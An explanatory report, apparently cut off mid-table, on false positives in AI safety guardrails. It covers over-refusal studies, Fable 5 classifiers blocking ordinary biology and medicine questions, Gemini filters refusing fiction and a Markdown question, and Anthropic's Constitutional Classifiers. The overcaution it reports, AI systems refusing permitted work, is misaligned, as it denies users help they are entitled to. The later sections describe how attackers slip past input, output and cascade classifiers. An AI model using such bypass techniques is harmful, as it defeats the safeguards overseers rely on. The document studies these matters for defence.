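Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on harmful and harmless prompts. The models that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Across 21 open models, however, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful answer |
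| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the usual trade-off, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata badly on both. The two studies tested different models and counted misses differently. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe, while Cui and colleagues checked only whether the model refused. The results are compatible if models differ in quality as well as strictness, as guardrails do.

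In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked over 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, their 2025 comparison, Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI found no product that was best at all three of stopping attacks, passing harmless prompts and responding quickly. Microsoft's Azure service got a perfect F1 score on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but 0.010 on a set of harmful ones, because it blocked hardly anything. The researchers also tested general language models as guardrails, with varied instructions. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step, its score rose from 0.925 to 0.983 on the harmful set but fell from 0.963 to 0.821 on the harmless set.

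F1 scores understate this trade-off. If a test set contains only one kind of prompt, a score of *F* means the guardrail judged a share *F* ÷ (2 − *F*) correctly. Assuming each set here contains only one kind, misses fell from 14% to 3% while false positives rose from 7% to 30%. Enkrypt's own product is among those the paper calls balanced, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but the trade-off also appears in models Enkrypt doesn't sell.

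Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* plots the share of harmful content that each guardrail catches against the share of safe content it allows, so buyers can see both kinds of error. The company, which tests AI models, ran 7,232 prompts from XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest through each guardrail. It found the usual trade-off between catching harmful content and allowing safe content, and recommends choosing a guardrail by which error is worse for the product. NVIDIA, its partner, makes several of the guardrails compared, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The headline score gives the three sets equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 prompts from real users.

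Those comparisons measure only the guardrail's verdict. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured what happened to the task. They connected six guardrails, in twelve configurations, to the same AI agent in a simulated household. The agent received 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions, such as starting a fire, disguised using five attack methods. The guardrails checked the instruction, the agent's plan or each action before it ran. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent.

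| Guardrail and what it checks | Attacks it never stopped | Attacks that caused the harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Safe tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | n/a | 47.7% | n/a | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec (actions) | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard (plan and image) | 66.1% | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard (plan) | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard (plan) | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
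| RoboSafe (actions) | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

No guardrail led on every measure. RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, but it blocked nine in ten safe tasks and made the agent take more than four times as long. Wang and colleagues observe that lost task completion roughly follows the false positive rate. The relation is close to proportional. If an agent that completes 64.8% of safe tasks lost 21.7% of those completions at random, it would complete 50.7%. With Llama Guard checking the plan, the agent completed 53.0%. So for this kind of agent, the false positive rate is a fair guide to how much safe work the guardrail prevents.

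One configuration is an exception to the trade-off in the table. When Llama Guard read the instruction instead of the plan, it both missed fewer attacks (40.0%) and wrongly blocked fewer safe tasks (2.7%). The same classifier can evidently do much better or worse depending on what it reads. The agents ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are well behind current models, so the absolute rates may not carry over to newer agents.

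### Fable 5 and 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test run around the launch of Fable 5, sent the model 120 ordinary exam questions one at a time through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test set. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
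| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, the control model, answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so Fable's safeguards caused the blocks, not the test software.

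The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, since all the blocks fell in four subjects that made up half the test. If questions like these were 3% of someone's requests, the same classifiers would block about 2% of that person's requests. The test also had only fifteen questions per subject. That is enough to establish that the true block rate for high-school biology was high (at least 78%, with 95% confidence). But the tester's finding that biology was blocked more often than virology is based on a difference of four questions, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The test included no harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers block those. The results may also go out of date, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time without changing the model.

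Larger evaluations had the same problem. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The classifier may react mainly to practical security work, which could explain why the cybersecurity figure is so much higher than the 0 of 15 above, since MMLU covers security concepts.

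### From requests to sessions

Suppose that a guardrail wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless requests and that its errors are independent. The share of sessions with at least one wrongful block, if each session has *n* requests, is then

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| False positive rate per request or action | Sessions of 40 interrupted | Sessions of 200 interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
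| 0.22% | 8.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.4% | 14.8% | 55.1% |

A guardrail that wrongly blocks 0.05% of a chatbot's requests would interrupt about 2% of sessions at 40 requests each. A coding agent may take 200 actions in a session, and wrongly blocking 0.4% of them would interrupt about 55% of sessions. The middle row is the upper limit for *BACGUARD*, so it could have no false positives in a test and still interrupt a third of long sessions. A company can make the same guardrail sound better or worse by choosing whether to report wrongful blocks per action or per session. For agents, an interruption can also be more serious than a refused question. In the test of Fable, a block came back as an error, which the tester warns can halt a larger job that depends on the answer.

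Real errors aren't independent, though. People tend to work in one field, so a user who asks one question about enzymes will probably ask another, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation processes the same suspicious words again at each turn. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even for inputs like "Hello". This may be because Claude Code sends other material along with the first message.

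Wrongful blocks can also be more common for requests that mention certain groups of people. In one test set, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts. An earlier version of Llama refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Clustering reduces the share of sessions interrupted but makes some users' experience much worse. If all the errors of the chatbot with a rate of 0.05% fall on 1% of users, who each have 5% of their requests blocked, only 0.9% of all sessions are interrupted, compared with 2% for independent errors. But the affected users are blocked in 87% of their sessions. An operator who wants to know whether overblocking drives people away therefore needs to count blocks per user as well as per session.

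### Wrong judgements and intended blocks

A guardrail can block a harmless request because the classifier misjudged it or because the operator's policy prohibits requests of that kind. Both are overblocks, and the user can't tell them apart, but they need different remedies. Better training can fix a misjudgement. If the policy covers the request, the operator has to narrow the policy, because a more accurate classifier would only block the request more reliably.

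Anthropic probably intended much of the blocking that the 120-question test found. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August, the company said it had expected "a high number of false positives" among biology users. So the test is better evidence of how broad the policy was than of how badly the classifier applied it.

Comparisons on shared test sets also depend on what the people who label the set count as harmful. A guardrail built for a stricter policy will appear to make false positives even where it does what its developer wanted. *BioSecBench-Refusal* concludes that no benchmark can prescribe one correct pattern of refusals for dual-use work (work that is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). A tester can partly account for differences in policy by labelling each prompt twice, once for whether it is harmless and once for whether the operator's written policy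 covers it.

That only works if the policy is public and precise. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable refused routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic diseases and questions from medical board exams. Anthropic's documentation describes a classifier for dual-use content and gives the example of predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Either that classifier was acting far outside its stated scope, or the refusals came from a safeguard that Anthropic hadn't described. The researchers couldn't tell which from the outside, but Anthropic could by checking which classifier fired on each question and what its instructions were.

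## The Gemini app's filters in August 2026: measuring the users lost to overblocking

In late August 2026, users of Google's Gemini app began complaining that it refused harmless requests. An anonymous blog collected the complaints and cited a fall in the app's store rating, from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. That figure probably isn't the store's rating, and no rating can show how many people left. A company could find out from its own logs, but the obvious method, comparing users who had a request blocked with users who didn't, can hide the harm that blocks do.

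### What users reported

According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), users traced the stricter filters to a version of the app from around August 26, whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Many complaints came from people writing fiction. On Google's support forum, they described scenes that stopped mid-sentence and mentions of blood that brought up a crisis helpline. Some said one flagged message could delete a whole conversation. Another user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, and the app blocked the question as a possible security risk.

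All of this comes from user reports. Google's recap, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), lists new models and features but no change to the filters. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, Google does acknowledge that the app may refuse reasonable prompts and give inappropriate answers to others. It says Gemini drafts several answers and runs a safety check on each before showing one.

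Some of the blocks on fiction may have been intended. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", including excessive blood and gore, but they also say that artistic context matters. These rules presumably allow a scene in which a character cuts their hand, but not a long torture scene. Without the blocked text, nobody outside Google can tell which kind of scene the app was blocking.

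The Markdown question may have triggered a different guardrail. The app also looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an AI system reads and intended to make it act against its user. When the app suspects this, it warns the user of security risks, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. That closely matches the complaint. If so, loosening the rules on violence or sex wouldn't have helped.

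Some of the complaints began before August. The AI Downside also mentions AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, where users say that answers vanish while the model is still writing them, even with the adjustable filters off. People had already been posting about this for months in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One of them had come to Gemini because they thought OpenAI's GPT models were getting worse, and now found Gemini's filters too aggressive.

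The claim that explicit images still got through comes from an open letter on the same forum, in which a user described 26 tests. The user reported that the blocked items included harmless character descriptions, while explicit anime-style images and banned text hidden in drawings got through. The AI Downside published its article on September 8 but dates the letter to August 9 in one place and September 9 in another. If the August date is right, the tests came before the update and can't show its effects.

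One person's 26 tests can show that misses happen, but not how often. Google says Gemini generates over 150 million images a day. If one in 100,000 were explicit and got through, that would be over 1,500 a day. The app may also use separate classifiers for text and images, in which case it could be too strict with one and too lax with the other without any trade-off between them.

### What the rating measured

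The AI Downside describes the fall from 4.66 to 3.86 as a fall in the app's Play Store rating, using figures from MWM, a company that analyses app markets. The articles in MWM's *Market intelligence* mostly compare the average of the reviews tagged to one version of an app with the average for the previous version. The Gemini figures are very probably these per-version averages rather than the app's Play Store rating.

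The number of ratings supports that reading. AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* lists 40.7 million Play Store ratings shortly before the update, with an average of 4.57 and about 646,000 new ratings a week. Lowering a simple average from 4.57 to 3.86 would take about 10 million one-star ratings. At the usual pace, that would take more than three months, even if every new rating were one star. Google Play gives recent ratings more weight, so the displayed average can fall faster, but a drop that large within two weeks is hard to believe.

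The app store may also have been misidentified. Users blamed a version whose number begins with 1.2026, as does that of the iPhone version MWM analysed in June, whereas APKMirror's *What's new in Google Gemini 1.0.995038376* lists Android versions from August and September under numbers beginning with 1.0. AppFollow's *Google Gemini* still showed an average of 4.7 from almost 2.3 million ratings on the US App Store in late September.

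The average rating for one version depends on who reviews the app soon after an update, and it varies a lot. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported a fall from 3.66 to 2.87 in June. That fall was nearly the same size as August's, but MWM attributed it to invented answers and missing image-editing tools. Ratings can also change when the app hasn't. AppFollow's *Google Play Ratings and Review drop down* (2026) reported that a Google Play fault in April and May cut new ratings and reviews by up to 60–80% for some apps, and that the missing ones were mostly positive.

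Even a better rating figure would be weak evidence of churn (users leaving a product or cancelling their subscriptions), because people can give the app one star and keep using it every day, or quit without writing a review. Reviews are more useful for alerting the operator to check the filters when many of them suddenly mention refusals.

### Why the losses are easy to overlook

A harmful answer produces evidence that other people can act on. In an earlier forum thread, *Urgent Concern Regarding NSFW Image Generation and User Safety in Gemini*, a user reported inappropriate images, and someone replying on Google's behalf asked for the exact prompts so that the team could reproduce the problem. A screenshot of the images could also reach a journalist or a regulator.

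Someone who gets a refusal may just close the app. The operator's records then show what looks like a correct block and, perhaps weeks later, a cancellation with no reason given. If the block also deletes the conversation, as some Gemini users say it does, the user can no longer send it to the operator.

Growth also makes the losses hard to see. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, and AppGoblin estimates that it gets 26 million new Android installs a week. If the filters had driven away a million users, new installs would have matched that number in about six hours.

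The people who left are the least likely to answer when asked what is wrong, so asking users doesn't solve this. In July a Google executive asked on X what Gemini still did badly. The most common complaints were about its reliability with Google's office software, its use of tools and the organisation of chats, according to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026).

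Some lost users never appear in Google's figures because they were using another developer's product. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes how a Gemini update in May 2025 disrupted apps for survivors of sexual violence, apparently by overriding the safety settings the apps' developers had chosen. If a survivor gave up on such an app, Google would have seen at most a little less traffic from one developer.

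### Why blocked users can look loyal

The simplest way to estimate how many users leave because of blocks is to check whether blocked users leave more often than others. This estimate can be far too low, because heavy users encounter more blocks by sending more requests and are also the least likely to leave.

Suppose a service wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and anyone it blocks at least once in a month becomes one percentage point more likely to leave. Suppose also that light users send 20 requests a month and heavy users send 400.

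| | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribers | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who meet a wrongful block | 2.0% | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Share who leave, among those without a block | 6% | 2% | 5.7% |
| Share who leave, among those with a block | 7% | 3% | 4.4% |

Blocks make users in both groups more likely to leave, but when the groups are combined, blocked users leave less often than unblocked users. An analyst who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that blocks do no harm.

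Timing can bias the comparison in the same direction. A user who leaves on the third of the month has had only three days to encounter a block. Counting blocks in one month and departures in the next avoids this bias.

Blocked users can also differ from other users in ways that make the blocks look more harmful than they are. For example, fiction writers are blocked more often, but they might be leaving anyway because a new model writes duller prose. In *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, part of the same AI Studio discussion, one user attributed a move to Claude Opus 4.6 to an "accumulation of issues", including a broken input window, the removal of an older model and long waits while the newer one reasoned. A log would show that this user encountered the filter and left, but not these other reasons for leaving.

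A useful estimate compares wrongly blocked users with similar users who weren't blocked. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 subscribers paying $20 a month and wrongly blocks 2% of them, or 20,000 people. If 8% of those people leave, compared with 5% of similar users, the company loses 1,600 subscribers instead of 1,000. The blocks account for the other 600, who were paying $12,000 a month.

The result depends heavily on the 5% rate. If 6% of comparable users actually leave, the loss is 400 subscribers, and if 8% leave, there is no loss.

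The $12,000 is also only the first month's loss. If 5% of subscribers leave in a normal month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months, so the 600 would have paid $240,000 in all. That is $12 for each person wrongly blocked, which can be included in the cost of a wrong block in the first section's cost rule. That section's example treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrong block, so a miss would cost about $1,200 if churn is the only cost and each person is blocked once. That figure is far too low for help with a nerve agent and far too high for a gory paragraph in a short story. Churn is therefore a good reason to relax filters on fiction, but not on weapons. It also leaves out the people who stay but don't get the help they asked for.

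### Three ways to get a fair comparison

The most reliable way to measure how many users leave because of overblocking is to vary the filter's threshold at random. Google can give some users a strict threshold and others a looser one, then count how many in each group leave. Random assignment means both groups contain about the same share of heavy users and fiction writers.

The effect is hard to detect because most people in either group never notice the difference. In the example with 600 lost subscribers, 5.06% of the strict group would leave, against 5% of a group with no wrongful blocks. With 500,000 people in each group, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.04 percentage points. The company would need about two million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

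It needs far fewer people if it scores every request against both thresholds and compares only those who send something that the strict threshold blocks and the looser one allows. With 10,000 such people in each group, the comparison is between 8% and 5%, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.35 points. The count has to start from each person's first such request, because being blocked may change what people ask later. Comparing the blocked people in the strict group with everyone in the looser group would bring back the heavy-user problem.

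Even a well-run experiment can miss some of the lost users. Annoyed subscribers on annual plans may not leave until their plans end, months later, and angry posts about overblocking put off people in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't capture that loss. The looser threshold may also let through more harm, but a company can limit that risk by testing only within its safety margin and excluding the most dangerous subjects.

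A company that doesn't want to experiment can compare users whose requests scored just above the blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the guardrail blocks at a score of 0.80, a request that scores 0.81 is hardly different from one that scores 0.79, and the people who sent them should be similar too. The company can use old logs if they contain the scores.

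The heavy-user problem returns if the company compares people who ever crossed the threshold with people who came close but never did, because heavy users have had more chances to cross it. Using only each person's first request near the threshold prevents this. It also helps with people who reword a blocked request until it passes, since their final request would otherwise fall just below the threshold and they would count as unblocked. However the company analyzes the data, the estimate covers only borderline requests, and a refusal to explain Markdown may annoy people much more than a refusal of a request that really is ambiguous.

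The last way is to stagger the rollout. The company introduces a stricter filter in some countries first and compares the change in churn there with the change in countries that don't have it yet, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly churn rises from 5.0% to 5.4% in the first countries and from 5.0% to 5.3% in the others. The filter then accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the increase, and the other 0.3 would have happened anyway.

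This works only if churn in the two sets of countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. A price rise or a rival's launch in one set would bias the comparison. Staggering by app version is worse, because keen users tend to update first, so the early group contains more heavy users. The method also works only if the company changes nothing else at the same time. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, three weeks after 3.6 Flash, so even Google might struggle to tell whether users were reacting to stricter filters or to a new model.

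### What is known about reactions to refusals

No AI company appears to have published a causal estimate of how many users it loses to refusals, although the large ones have the logs and users needed for all three methods. The public evidence is mostly about what people think of a refusal when they see one.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which 480 participants rated 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. The researchers varied the user's motive and the way the model responded. The motive hardly affected the ratings. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine leading models the researchers examined rarely answered this way.

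*"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal. Participants found a short refusal without any reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. A company could therefore lose fewer users at the same false positive rate by improving how its model refuses. But people in these studies were rating answers for researchers and had no subscription to cancel, so halving negative perceptions may not halve the number of users who leave.

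*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measures something closer to a real choice. It uses nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and also less often than refusals for technical reasons. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive. Arena users always see a second answer next to the refusal, so the results probably exaggerate the effect for someone who uses a single app, though they may be about right for someone with two chatbots open.

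### Users who move to less guarded models

Some users turn to another model when one blocks them. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer was unwilling to apply for an exemption, which required identification and a wait of several business days, so they switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

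A count of cancellations could miss this, since the engineer may still be paying for Claude and sending only the security work elsewhere. To catch these partial departures, a company has to track whether people stop asking about a subject after a block, as well as whether they close their accounts. Coding-agent users can also keep the product but switch off its permission checks, which doesn't count as churn either.

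Moves like this also change what the guardrail achieves. The engineer notes that criminals already use models without safeguards and don't need anyone's approval. As with the flaws in Amazon's report, a block prevents little harm if another model can do the same job. If Claude is much better than the alternatives, the block hinders attackers but also leaves defenders with a weaker tool.

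## Constitutional Classifiers: a cheap check on everything and a careful one on what it flags

Operators can loosen a filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, but few would loosen one that blocks requests for help with nerve agents. The only good alternative is to make the filter more accurate at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are the best-documented attempt to do this. Anthropic published the first generation in January 2025 and the second in January 2026.

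### Written rules and synthetic examples

To train its classifiers, Anthropic first writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on what is forbidden and allowed (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. It allows school chemistry, cooking, cleaning products and dozens of other subjects. The allowed list even includes unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to catch only one kind of harm.

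A version of Claude that Anthropic trained to help with anything then writes requests and answers for each rule. The team multiplies these examples by translating, rewording and disguising them in the style of known bypasses. It also adds harmless requests collected from contractors. When a new threat appears, the team can change a rule and generate new examples in bulk, without waiting for real attacks.

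The allowed list reduces misses as well as false positives. Adding examples based on it improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%. This is probably because the team caps the share of harmless requests the system may block, then picks the thresholds that catch the most attacks within that cap. A classifier that gives school chemistry high scores needs a high threshold to stay under the cap, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

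The first generation used two classifiers. One read the request. The other read the answer as Claude wrote it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system. With safety training alone, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. However, in about 1% of simulated attacks, the user would have seen harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

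### The first generation: from 44% of traffic to 0.38 points

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype was impractical as a product because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

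The team then expanded the allowed list, recalibrated the thresholds, varied the training examples more and switched to a smaller classifier model. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. With rules for chemical weapons only, it raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points. The best-known results of the first generation all come from this chemical-weapons version:

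| | Claude alone | With classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals on real traffic | baseline | +0.38 points |
| Computation | baseline | +23.7% |

The rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes in its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the rise wasn't statistically significant.

The classifiers affected people who ask about chemistry much more than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related requests in a public set of chatbot conversations were blocked. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the exam set used in the outside test of Fable, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem came at least partly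 from the classifier's limited ability in advanced chemistry.

Automated attacks are also a weaker test than attacks by people who can adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got answers to all eight test questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal bypass.

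### Reading the answer together with the conversation

Further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. One kind scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. The other gets the model to word its answer so that it looks harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't see the question.

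In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both checks with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then reads the answer in batches as Claude writes it, always along with the conversation so far. An answer in coded language is much easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code, so the extra context can reduce either overblocking or underblocking without increasing the other.

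To compare the two designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paid people to attack them. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 high-risk bypasses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate per attempt.

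The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two separate checks. It used a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, to read answers as well as requests, while the old output classifier was a small model.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Whether a second check lowers misses or false positives depends on how the operator combines the two. Let the checks have miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and false positive rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and suppose their errors are independent. If either check can block, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it:

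miss rate = *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub>

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>), or roughly *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> when both are small.

If both checks must agree before the system blocks anything, the formulas swap. False positives multiply, and misses roughly add. For two checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, the results are:

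| | Misses | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools that test computer systems for weaknesses, models this with a parameter ρ. When the first check misjudges a request, the second makes the same mistake with probability ρ and otherwise judges independently. Even a small overlap removes much of the benefit of the second check. With ρ at 0.2 rather than 0, the miss rate when either can block rises from 1% to 2.8%, and the false positive rate when both must agree rises from 0.01% to 0.21%. With ρ at 1, the second check adds nothing. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to the same underlying model come close to ρ = 1.

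A cascade blocks a request only if both checks flag it, so a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. Making the first check very easy to trigger keeps these added misses low, which matters for dangerous subjects. Suppose the first check misses 1% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, the second on its own misses 5% and wrongly flags 0.5%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 5.95% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.05% of harmless ones. Compared with the second check alone, misses rise by about one percentage point and false positives fall by 90%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the share of blocks that are correct rises from 1.9% to 15.8%.

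That reduction again assumes independent errors. If the first check also flags every harmless request that the second would wrongly block, the false positive rate stays at 0.5%. It can't rise above that, because a request is blocked only if the second check also flags it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of detectors that need little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its strongest classifier used alone. They think the weak first stage was removing some of the strong one's false positives.

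They also warn that attackers may undo this advantage. When either check can block, an attacker has to get past both, but in a cascade, getting past one is enough. Anyone who finds a reliable way past the first check will never face the second. A first check that misses 1% of attacks written for another system may miss far more of those written to get past it.

### The cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade to reduce the computation the exchange classifier needed. The second stage used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first used a model about a third of its size. The team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. The old design would have refused everything flagged, but in the cascade most flags only led to some extra computation.

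This system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. The newer second-stage classifier cut computation threefold on its own, and the cascade cut it by a further factor of about 1.8. Attackers found 5 high-risk bypasses in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Anthropic also uses a two-stage check on the actions of Claude Code.

The small first-stage model now accounted for about 77% of the computation because it had to read everything. To reduce the total much further, the team needed a first check that took almost no computation.

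### A probe inside the model

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reuses these activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation required by a probe and a separate classifier, using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

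Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. One was to average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop an answer.

The second change is needed because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. The heavy penalty is appropriate because a single flag stops the answer in live use.

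The researchers compared the classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe did better than the small first-stage model and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. These mistakes would have added to the overblocking of scientists if the probe had been the only check, but they are acceptable in a first stage as long as the second stage corrects them.

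### Combining the two scores

The final system has a probe as its first stage and a Haiku 4.5 exchange classifier as its second. When the probe's score for an exchange exceeds a threshold, the classifier scores the exchange too. The system then makes its decision on a weighted combination:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

This differs from requiring both checks to flag a request, because an extreme score from one check can outweigh a borderline score from the other. The bell-curve example from the first section, with average scores of 0 and 3, shows why that helps. The comparison uses two such checks whose errors are independent, and sets the thresholds so that every method blocks 2.3% of harmless requests.

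| Method | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- |
| One check alone | 15.9% |
| Either can block | 5.5% |
| Both must agree | 4.9% |
| Average of the two scores | 1.2% |

Averaging does best because it uses how far each score is from the threshold, which a yes-or-no vote ignores. But it helps less when the checks make the same mistakes. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, averaging misses 7.2%. If the correlation is 0.9, it misses 14.1%, hardly better than one check.

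The probe is useful because it uses different information from the external classifier. On the recorded attacks, its scores correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two external classifiers did, and it used less compute. The researchers tuned the weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

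### What improved, and by how much

Cunningham and colleagues report results for all four systems on the same measures.

| System | Computation (separate checks = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
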